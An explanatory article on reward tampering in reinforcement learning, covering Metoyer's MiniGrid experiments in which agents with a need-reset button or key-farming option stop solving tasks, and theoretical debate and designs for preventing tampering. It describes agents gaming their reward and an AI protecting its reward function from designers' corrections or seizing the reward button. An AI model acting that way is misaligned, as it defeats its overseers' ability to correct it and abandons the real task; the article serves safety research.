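Both tasks come from MiniGrid. One is DoorKey, the key-and-door task described earlier, on an eight-by-eight grid. In the other, KeyCorridor, the agent has to pick up a ball behind a locked door, and according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the key is hidden in another room. Metoyer used the smallest version of KeyCorridor, with a limit of 270 steps, compared with 640 in DoorKey.

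The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area of cells. It has seven actions: turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up, dropping, operating a door, and "done", which normally does nothing. It earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for succeeding at step t, where T is the time limit, and 0 for failing. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes the task as difficult for classical algorithms because this reward is sparse.

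The agent also has three needs, which start each episode at 0.5:

- *Explore* falls by 0.1 when the agent sees a view that is new in that episode.
- *Grasp* falls to zero when the agent picks something up.
- *Open* falls to zero when the door opens, closes or unlocks.

In KeyCorridor, only picking up a key relieves the second need, and only opening the door that was locked at the start relieves the third. At each step, a need h changes according to

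hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g − s·eₜ

and the software keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here g is the growth per step, eₜ is 1 if the relieving event occurred and 0 if it did not, and s is the size of the relief (0.1 for exploring and 1 for the other two). The drive is again the sum of the squared needs, and a fall in it earns reward. Picking up the key at the start of an episode therefore earns almost 0.25. At a growth of 1/160, an unrelieved need climbs from 0.5 to 1 in 80 steps, and at 1/40 it does so in 20.

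### The reset action and the learner

In the runs with a reset, "done" set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the very start of an episode earns 0.75, the whole starting drive. At the slower growth rate, each need grows back to about 0.04 over the next seven steps, so a second press then earns only about 0.006.

PPO raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected. The surplus is the action's *advantage*. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. The fraction was 20 per cent in Metoyer's runs.

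Many versions of PPO also normalize the advantages. They replace each advantage A with

(A − mean)/standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from a batch of recent steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this often helps in practice, but that the statistics can be noisy when the batch is small. Metoyer trained agents with and without normalization, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal for farming.

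Each run lasted two million steps. A run counted as having learned the task if the agent's average success rate over the last tenth of training was at least 90 per cent. Runs with and without the reset used the same random seeds. Other comparison agents received only the task reward, a novelty bonus, or a fixed bonus for each event.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments. For the last three rounds, he also recorded a cryptographic hash of the predictions file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the hash to confirm that the published predictions match the recorded ones, but the dates of the records are self-reported.

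### Learning collapses

The DoorKey experiment tested two growth rates, each with and without normalization, using 20 runs per condition. The share of steps spent on the reset is the median over the last tenth of training.

| Growth per step | Normalization | Learned without reset | Learned with reset | Steps spent on reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6 |
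| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9 |

Altogether, agents learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, at a growth of 1/160 with normalization on, they learned the task in all 20 runs without the reset and in none with it. Metoyer had expected 6 successes there.

The resettable signal was also worse than having no internal signal. With normalization on, agents trained on the task reward alone learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 for agents with needs and a reset. Agents trained on the task reward alone also learned KeyCorridor in every run. With normalization off, the DoorKey comparison is uninformative because agents with only the task reward never learned the task either.

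### Finishing the task earned more reward

An episode that ends in failure earns no task reward, so its return cannot exceed the cap of 0.75, however often the agent presses the button. Success is worth about twice that. In a DoorKey layout that needs 17 steps, the median length, an agent that resets its needs once and then goes straight to the goal earns a task reward of about 0.97, or 0.82 after discounting. The reset adds 0.75, and regrowth of the needs at the slower rate subtracts about 0.03 at most, for a total of about 1.54.

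Metoyer made this comparison on 200 sampled layouts of each task. For each layout, Metoyer used a search to find the shortest solution, then replayed it with either one reset at the start or a second just before the goal as well. The better of these two routes returned at least 1.462 on every layout. In DoorKey, at the slower growth rate, one reset was best on 143 layouts and two on the other 57. At the faster rate, two were best on all 200. In KeyCorridor, one was always best. So the most rewarding of these routes do include tampering, but only once or twice on the way to the goal.

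The button adds little to such a route because the key and the door would have relieved the needs anyway. On a smaller, simplified grid, where Metoyer could calculate the optimal policy exactly, the button raised that policy's return by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

Metoyer made the comparison on the 200 layouts only after the experiments, and assumed an agent that can see the entire grid. The trained agents saw only part of it and would have needed extra steps to search. Those steps alone are unlikely to reverse the ranking, because an agent that took 100 steps to reach the goal in DoorKey would still add about 0.32 to whatever it earned from its needs.

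### What the agents did instead

Agents with the reset action still picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of DoorKey episodes, depending on the setting, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Their episodes ran for more than 600 steps on average, close to the limit.

Metoyer replayed the 80 final policies on the 200 layouts. The drive stayed low throughout, averaging between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start. The agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the cap from their needs and almost nothing from the task, so their total return was less than half that of the best routes. The paper's title, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes this state.

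However, the policies in the runs with the reset were close to random. Metoyer measured this by their entropy, which is highest, at 1.946, when an agent chooses all seven actions equally often. Median entropy ranged from 1.844 to 1.935 with the reset and from 0.067 to 1.138 in the corresponding runs without it, so the agents without the reset had become much less random.

A random agent would press the reset on 14.3 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when the needs grew at the slower rate, and more often at the faster rate. One might expect this, since a reset earns more when the needs have had time to grow.

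### Learned to wirehead, or failed to learn?

The results could mean either that the agents learned to wirehead or that they failed to learn the task and kept acting almost at random with a reset button available.

Some of the evidence supports the first description. With normalization on, the share of steps spent on the reset rose early in training. After 200,000 steps, the median was 25 per cent at the slower growth rate and 71 per cent at the faster one, a share too high to arise by chance. In three of the four settings, agents also ended up pressing the reset far more often than agents for whom it did nothing. High entropy is compatible with learning, since a policy that presses the reset on 27 per cent of steps and divides the rest equally among the other actions has an entropy of 1.89, close to the maximum.

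But the term "wireheading" fits few of these agents, because it suggests that they had a working way to do the task and dropped it. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically for the first time within about 27,000 steps. It went on to fail in 77 of those runs. The agent had partly learned the task before its success rate fell in only 7 of the 77. In the other 70, it reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it.

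Metoyer uses the word "wireheading" in the title but cautions against saying that PPO learns to tamper. He considers it safer to say that "PPO fails to learn the task, its policy stays diffuse", and that its rate of pressing the reset changes with the growth rate. This describes most runs better. The reset caused the failure, since agents on the same seeds usually succeeded without it, but the resulting behaviour was mostly unskilled. The runs with normalization at the faster growth rate come closest to learned tampering.

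*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a follow-up on drives chosen by automated search, describes the first result more strongly, saying the agents "learned to press it and stopped solving the task". For most runs, the earlier training logs do not support the claim that the agents stopped solving the task. The follow-up did reproduce the collapse, with successes falling from 20 in 20 runs to 4. Its agents also ended up pressing less often than chance.

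### Why learning may have failed

The reward formula provides part of the explanation. Without resets, the needs guide the agent toward the key and the door, because each earns a large reward the first time. At the slower growth rate, an agent that picks up the key ten steps after a reset earns only about 0.004 instead of 0.25. Frequent resets therefore remove most of the guidance and leave the agent with little more than the task reward.

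A loss of guidance could explain the failures with normalization off, where the task reward alone was never enough to learn DoorKey. But it cannot explain the failures with normalization on, where the task reward alone was often enough and agents with the reset did worse than a loss of guidance would predict.

Metoyer offers a further explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects most of the cap. After that, it mainly learns from the needs when to press. At the slower growth rate with normalization, agents late in training pressed the reset about 125 times in each batch of 2,048 steps, while a typical run reached the goal about once in 14 batches. Normalization rescales each advantage by the spread within its batch, so the frequent small rewards from the needs may determine that spread and weaken the effect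 of the occasional success.

Another possible explanation is the small bonus for randomness that PPO received in every run, a common way to encourage exploration. An agent that already earns 93 per cent of the cap can gain very little by timing its resets better, so even a small bonus might keep its policy near uniform. Metoyer never varied the bonus and calls it the most important setting to test.

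Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a similar failure when they trained language models in simple text grid worlds. In a boat race, the models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile, which rewarded each pass, and never completed a lap. The two largest models settled at a reward of about 22 out of a maximum of roughly 50, so they too were stuck with a policy that was poor even by their own reward. A small bonus for randomness did not help, and a larger one made the models produce incoherent text.

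The obstacle was probably different in the two studies. Çağatan and Zhao report that their models never tried the better strategy during training, so the learning algorithm had no success to reinforce. Nearly all of Metoyer's agents reached the goal, many early, but did not learn from it.

### A price on each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost for every press. These DoorKey runs used the slower growth rate and normalization.

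| Cost per press | Learned the task | Steps spent on reset (%) | Median episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 | 22 |

A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button was enough to get the agents to do the task in every run, although 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode. Agents learned more slowly with the button than without it. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 60 per cent with a penalty of 0.1, 82 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent with no reset available.

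A penalty of 0.1 per press is enough to stop the agent from using the reset, even though the first press earns 0.75, because most of that 0.75 is relief the agent would get from the key and the door anyway. In the simplified grid, the optimal policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. PPO's behaviour also changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1.

That agreement may be a coincidence. Metoyer tested no penalties in between, and the simplified grid leaves out the need to explore. The total penalty for an unskilled agent may matter more. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, for a total penalty of 0.9 at the lower setting and 9.1 at the higher one. The second figure is many times larger than anything else the agent can gain or lose in an episode, so it pushes PPO strongly toward abandoning the button early.

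Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and that only about 3 of 20 would learn the task. Penalties can also work where the exploit earns nearly the maximum reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot that could either remove dirt or hide it from a cheap sensor. The robot learned to hide the dirt, and penalizing the specific behaviours it used stopped it from doing so. In both studies, the designer knew in advance which actions to penalize.

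### Farming the key

Agents without a reset action could still farm their need to grasp by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. The faster that need grows back, the more reward each pick-up gives. In DoorKey with normalization on, farming became much more common as the growth rate increased. No agent farmed at rates of 1/160 or slower, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, all 10 agents farmed by the original count, or 9 by a later, stricter one.

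The farmers at 1/20 spent about half their actions or more on picking up and dropping, and their episodes lasted the full 640 steps. This kept one need low while the other two rose almost to 1, which brought the drive to about 2. An agent whose drive starts at 0.75 therefore gets a total of about −1.25 from its needs. The measured returns were between −1.54 and −1.27.

A little farming can be worthwhile. At this growth rate, the best route Metoyer found included one extra drop and pick-up on 199 of the 200 layouts. The farmers are a case of learner failure because they repeated the cycle and never went to the goal.

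Metoyer suspected that agents got stuck in this cycle because they began farming before they had discovered the goal. If so, starting some of them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. A formula based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight on intrinsic reward predicted that lowering the discount factor to 0.95 would cut farming to at most 2 of 10 agents, but 7 of 10 farmed, the same as before.

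Advantage normalization did matter. At a growth of 1/40, across three weights on the intrinsic reward, 27 of 60 agents farmed with normalization and none of 60 did without it. Metoyer had not predicted this, but a registered repeat showed the same effect, with 9 of 20 agents farming with normalization and none of 20 without it. Those 9 agents are the 9 runs in the table above that failed to learn DoorKey without a reset.

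Other researchers have seen normalization cause broadly similar problems. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a study of PPO for language models, found that normalization magnifies the small advantages that remain when a policy is close to its optimum. *DEIR* (2023), which introduced a curiosity reward, reports that normalization sometimes trapped agents in poor policies in the ProcGen games, though not in MiniGrid. Neither study shows why normalization led to farming in DoorKey. Without normalization, agents with only the task reward stopped learning DoorKey altogether, and agents with a reset failed with or without it, so switching it off is not a general remedy.

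Agents trained without normalization still respond to intrinsic reward. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, all 20 agents trained without normalization farmed the bonus. They averaged about 297 pick-ups and an intrinsic return of 77 per episode, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Farming the bonus is therefore an optimal or near-optimal exploit, whereas farming the needs loses reward.

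In KeyCorridor, no agent was still farming at the end of training, although Metoyer had predicted 12 of 20 at the fastest growth rate. Agents did farm earlier in training. At the fastest rate, key pick-ups peaked at a median of about 28 per episode, compared with 6 for agents with only the task reward, and fell to between 1 and 2 by the end. KeyCorridor proved easier than DoorKey, which may have helped agents stop farming, but Metoyer did not test this.

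### Failed predictions and misleading labels

Metoyer registered 94 predictions and tests and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. In one failure not described above, needs that grow back did not make agents hurry, although he had expected them to. Agents whose needs never grew back first learned DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, against 312,000 for agents whose needs had a growth of 1/160.

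The failures led Metoyer to drop farming from the paper's title after KeyCorridor and to change the explanation of the collapse from agents losing a skill to agents never acquiring it. The count of hypotheses is only a rough measure of the predictions' accuracy, because Metoyer chose the grouping and many of the 94 tests overlap. For example, five of the failures concern the same outcome at a cost of 0.1.

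Some of the successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Metoyer labelled an agent a "tamperer" if it pressed the reset at least once per episode and a "tamper-looper" if it pressed more than five times. All 80 DoorKey agents with the reset received both labels, which confirmed one prediction with a very small p-value. But an agent that acts at random for 640 steps presses the reset about 91 times. The labels mostly measured how long the episodes lasted, and episodes last longest when an agent has not learned the task. The share of steps spent on the reset avoids this problem.

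The label for farming had the same problem, since any agent with more than five repeated events per episode counted as a farmer. In an early comparison, the rule classed all 10 agents as farmers even though they received a bonus only for the first event of each kind. It also classed most agents with a reset as farmers when normalization was off. In the same setting, agents with only the task reward, which had no motive signal to farm, picked up objects a median of 5.69 times per episode. Metoyer therefore bases the claims about farming on runs without a reset, and lists these errors among 13 corrections at the end of the paper.

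### Two small grids and one learner

All the results come from two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO. Other learning rates, larger networks or another algorithm might avoid the collapse. The button was always within reach and, except in the price experiment, pressing it carried no penalty. If the button were harder to reach, the agent would press it by chance much less often, and so might learn the task first.

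The software that detected events also had faults. In each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment, it missed every door event during the first training episode, and it never counted a pick-up or door change on an episode's last step. The cap still holds because it does not depend on which events occur, but Metoyer could not say how the faults affected learning. A collapse still occurred in the follow-up, which used a corrected detector but a different set of needs.

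Metoyer did not test whether agents can wirehead other motive signals as easily. One example he gives is a novelty bonus based on a memory that the agent can erase. This bonus would have no comparable cap, because the agent could collect it again for familiar places after each erasure.

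## When an agent has reason to tamper, and designs meant to prevent it

Metoyer's agents pressed the reset by chance from the start, because it was one of only seven actions. The older worry about tampering is that a more capable agent might work out what produces its reward and then plan to change it. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent would have any reason to.

### The argument that a capable agent will tamper

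Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 whenever a scanner at the shelf registers a parcel. A maintenance terminal can make the scanner register a parcel at every step. The argument that a capable robot will use the terminal has four premises:

- The robot models its reward process. It can predict that a signal from the scanner brings reward even if there is no parcel.
- It can influence that process, here by driving to the terminal and entering a command.
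- It values future reward as measured, so a false parcel counts as much as a real one.
- Tampering costs less than earning the same reward through the task.

If honest work earns 0.05 per step on average and the discount factor is 0.99, working forever has a return of 5. If the terminal is 50 steps away and the robot earns nothing on the way, tampering has a return of about 60. Honest work becomes the better plan only when the terminal is more than about 300 steps away. A robot that valued only real parcels would gain nothing by going to the terminal.

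Everitt and Hutter put the argument into a formula. A reward-maximising agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

where the sum runs over all states s and rewards r. B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to reaching state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it gives to observing reward r in that state. The formula takes no account of why a reward is high. If a chess program earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a game that it expects to win 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.2. Jamming its sensor at 1 is worth 1.

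They contrast this with a *utility agent*, which maximises Σ B(s | a) u(s). Here u scores states of the world, such as positions on the board, not the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by jamming the sensor. But someone has to write u, which is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the designers can't read the agent's internal description of the world.

The grid world in *AIXIjs* demonstrates the argument. The agent plans six steps ahead, and at first it searches the grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Once the tile that alters its sensors comes within six steps, it stops searching and goes straight to that tile. From then on, every action is equally rewarding, and the agent does nothing useful. Before it changed course, an observer would have seen an agent looking for reward in the intended way. The demonstration confirms that the conclusion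 follows from the four premises, but its designer built all of them into the program.

### Does training make reward the goal?

The most disputed premise is that the agent values reward as measured. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) rejects it in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He is mainly concerned with algorithms such as PPO, which use reward to update the agent's network during training. When an action brings reward, the update makes the network more likely to choose that action in similar situations. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the action.

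Suppose the trained robot then discovers a button that gives it reward. TurnTrout argues that the robot will judge pressing the button by what it already cares about. Pressing would train the robot to press again, and it would then clear away less rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

TurnTrout considers the objection that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. He answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the best policy, but they assume that the agent explores enough to discover the exploit, and he thinks a real agent would not.

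PPO does not require an agent to plan, so one might expect the objection to fail for agents that do. Steve Byrnes argues otherwise in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides a planning agent into two parts, a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. The editing process acts only when there is a prediction error:

error = reward received − reward predicted

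For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and the prediction error falls to zero. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. No error remains, so the editing process does not make the signals themselves desirable. The credit stays with the concept learned first. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

The agent may still give the reward signal some credit for an unexpected reward if it happens to be thinking about the signal when the reward arrives. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak kind to be the more likely problem.

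Neither essay concludes that such agents would be safe. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the editing process by default, because the edits threaten its existing desires. TurnTrout relays a similar point from Quintin Pope, that an AI might take control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. An agent that did this to continue its task would be tampering without wireheading.

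The objection is disputed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern replied to TurnTrout that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of this disagreement is about words. A learning algorithm is designed to adjust policies toward higher reward, but the resulting policy does not necessarily pursue reward. TurnTrout accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which *AIXIjs* is based, would wirehead, but he does not think that training produces anything like it. The four premises therefore hold by construction for some agents, but whether the third holds for trained agents is an empirical question.

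### What each side predicts

The clearest test would use an agent that understands an exploit but has never tried it. If the agent maximises measured reward, it should use the exploit as soon as it is available and looks worthwhile. TurnTrout predicts that an agent trained to care about its task will decline. Byrnes thinks the agent might or might not use it, depending on how much credit has been assigned to the reward signal. An agent with no model of its reward process has no basis for choosing an untried exploit, so it would find one only by accident.

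People disagree much less about an agent that stumbles on the exploit early in training. TurnTrout agrees that the agent will become more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do.

Metoyer's experiments with the reset action are of this second kind. With advantage normalization on, the agents pressed more often early in training, as both sides would expect. The results do not settle the dispute, because PPO gave these agents no explicit model for predicting the effects of a press.

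In a later essay, TurnTrout withdraws part of the objection, his argument that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now thinks reward is more likely to become a model's main goal than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not cause this.

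He also states what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, a model would have to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been instructed or specifically trained to maximise reward. Writing the expected answers into a program to pass its tests would not count, because that exploits the task's specification rather than the reward process.

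### Mapping incentives with a causal diagram

Since no one can yet be sure what a trained agent will pursue, some researchers look for designs in which tampering would not benefit even a perfect maximiser. Everitt and colleagues analyse these designs with *causal influence diagrams*. A square represents a decision, a diamond something the agent maximises, and a circle anything else that can vary. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

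A small diagram for the robot has a square for its action, circles for the parcels on the shelf and for the reward function, and a diamond for the reward. Solid arrows form two routes from the action to the reward:

action → parcels on the shelf → reward

action → reward function → reward

The agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on such a route. The designer wants the robot to use the first route and wants to remove the second. Separating a language model's self-grades from its reward removes a similar route, as the next section discusses.

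A diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the diagram still shows a way to tamper, but the agent gains nothing by using it.

The analysis also depends on a correct causal diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it starts from a given diagram. A designer who forgets the maintenance terminal might leave out the arrow from the action to the reward process and approve an unsafe robot. The diagram also shows what would help an agent earn reward, which may differ from what a particular learner does. For example, Metoyer's PPO agents failed at a task that their reward favoured.

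### Judging plans by the current reward function

One way to remove the second route is to have the agent judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, a standard agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The alternative is to maximise

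Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

which applies the present function Θₖ to all later states. If the robot considers rewriting its reward function to return 1,000 at every step, it scores that future by today's function. Today's function counts parcels, and the plan delivers none.

The reward function may still change for other reasons, such as a correction by the designer, and the agent will then act on the new function. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to protect its present function, even from legitimate corrections. An agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions has no reason to protect or change that function.

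Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and visiting the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between +1 and −1. The table includes two further designs, in which the agent learns what the user wants.

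| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Reward from whichever function is in force at the time | Makes both rewards positive, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward from the present function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Reward from the present function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds |
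| The user's true preference, inferred from what the user provides | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

Judging plans by the current reward function works only if that function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might rewrite it to seem more cooperative. The function must also score states of the world and not its own settings. A design in which the agent allows for later changes to the function also requires that the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

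If an agent infers the user's preference, the designer has to give it a correct account of how the user's behaviour relates to that preference, including in data the agent may have corrupted. The agent might also interrogate the user forcefully to get more information, or ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. The last design in the table needs an agent that can predict what the user would have done in circumstances that never occurred.

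### False inputs need another remedy

Judging plans by the current reward function does not prevent Metoyer's reset action, which alters the function's input but not the function itself. A remedy has to change what the function receives.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In another version of the diamond grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. This increases the reward if the reward function counts diamonds in the image. But an agent with a good model of the world knows the added diamonds are fake, so its beliefs about the real ones stay the same. A warehouse robot that resets its hunger variable would likewise know that its battery is no fuller.

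This works only if the agent's model represents the facts that matter for the task, which requires observations that sometimes reveal those facts. The reward function must also interpret the model's internal states correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. Finally, the agent must have no reason to tamper with the model. Everitt and colleagues remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model will guide all its later actions.

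Another option is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations, which includes the agent taping up the picture. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward exactly that policy. In their grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. A designer who knew this much could program the policy directly, so the result is mainly useful as proof that such a reward function can exist.

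Everitt and Hutter propose *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent assigns a probability C(u) to each utility function u that the designer might have. Without a further restriction, the agent can still tamper by manipulating the evidence.

In their chess example, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at +1, the reading fits only the second possibility. The agent would then be certain that losing is good, so the plan scores 1, while a neutral position scores 0 under either possibility.

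The remedy is to allow an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In words, the rewards the agent expects to observe must match those it would expect from its beliefs about the designer's utility. After a loss, those beliefs predict −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, but a jammed sensor is certain to read +1. The rule therefore forbids the action. Losing with an honest sensor scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

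Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

which no longer contains the observed reward. Nobody has to list the forbidden ways of tampering. But the two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensors are honest, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee this in general. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. And the rule permits some tampering, such as jamming the sensor at 0 in a neutral position, although the agent gains nothing from it.

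In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor gave the highest reading whatever happened. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states where the sensor was accurate.

### A working version of current-value judgments

These proposals are mostly theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a related idea into standard learning algorithms. Their system decides whether a learner should learn from a new experience by asking how the learner's current values would rate the result. It runs the check whenever a reward differs enough from what the learner predicted:

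1. It copies the learner and trains one copy with the new experience and one without it.
2. It tries out the two resulting policies from the same starting positions.
3. It scores both with the learner's present estimates of reward and future value.
4. It keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three tasks with simulated bodies. The protected learners performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws.

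Both kinds of learner started from the same pretrained networks and the same exploit-free data, so keeping the exploit out of early training was not enough to protect the ordinary learners. This is some evidence against relying on TurnTrout's advice for simple learners. It is not evidence against the advice itself, because he recommends waiting until the agent can foresee what the exploit would do to it, and these learners never could.

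The method depends heavily on the clean data. In one grid world, the protected learner behaved like an ordinary one without pretraining, but 300 steps were enough to protect it in every run. Opryshko and colleagues also removed the check and froze the reward model after pretraining. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection may come from the clean data alone. If those data already teach the learner to value a loophole, the check will not reject it.

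The method again needed a separate fix for false inputs. In a tomato-watering task, the agent could reach a bucket that made every tomato appear watered. The method kept the agent from using the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Searching for drives that resist tampering

Instead of analysing incentives in advance, a designer could try many reward functions and keep the one that works best. Metoyer tests this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or changing a door or opening a box. Every need had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of regrowth, for a total of twelve parameters. The reward was the fall in

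V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²

where hₖ is the level of need k and wₖ is its weight, which could be negative.

Metoyer compared two search methods. One drew 120 candidates at random. The other, CMA-ES, produced 120 candidates over 12 generations, using the results of earlier generations to generate later ones. PPO trained on each candidate three times in DoorKey and three times in UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door, for 1,440 runs. Another 120 runs retested the three best candidates from each method, bringing the total to 1,560.

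The retest changed the ranking. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before, and all three random-search finalists scored higher. Picking the best of many candidates from only three runs per task may have favoured lucky ones, but that would not explain why the random-search finalists improved.

Metoyer then tested the winner from each method in 20 new runs per task, including a larger KeyCorridor task that the search had never used. The table gives the average success rate over all of training.

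| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Metoyer's earlier hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched drives helped on every task. On the held-out task, the CMA-ES winner beat the random-search winner, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. But only 4 of the CMA-ES winner's 20 runs reached the 90 per cent success rate that counted as learning the task, while all 20 runs with the hand-designed needs did. On KeyCorridor, two of those three needs respond only to picking up a key or opening the locked door, so the designer had already told the agent which events matter. The evidence for transfer is also narrow because it comes from one held-out task.

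Metoyer then added a reset action, which the search had not included, and retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner. The winner's weights are all positive, so a reset at the start of an episode earns the entire starting drive of 0.64. Average success over training fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and only 4 of 20 runs learned the task, down from all 20. Agents trained on the task reward alone had done better than the agents with the reset, averaging 0.286, although on different random seeds.

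The internal reward gave little sign of the failure. Agents with the reset earned an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, slightly more than the 0.592 earned by agents without it.

Metoyer concludes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains" and recommends including any exploit the designer can anticipate. The winning reward is consistent with this. Agents could pick things up repeatedly during the search, and the reward that CMA-ES found gives credit only for the first pickup in each episode, so agents cannot farm pickups for more reward. Metoyer did not test whether other candidates lost because of farming.

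The lesson rests on one searched reward on one task, with no penalty for pressing the reset. In the earlier experiments, a penalty for each press was enough to restore learning. It is also unknown whether a search that included the reset would have found a reward that resisted it. The formula allows such a reward, because the agent would lose reward by resetting if the needs had enough negative weight. But negative weights also penalise the agent for relieving those needs, so a resistant reward might have helped less with learning the task.

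## Language models rewarded for their own confidence or grades

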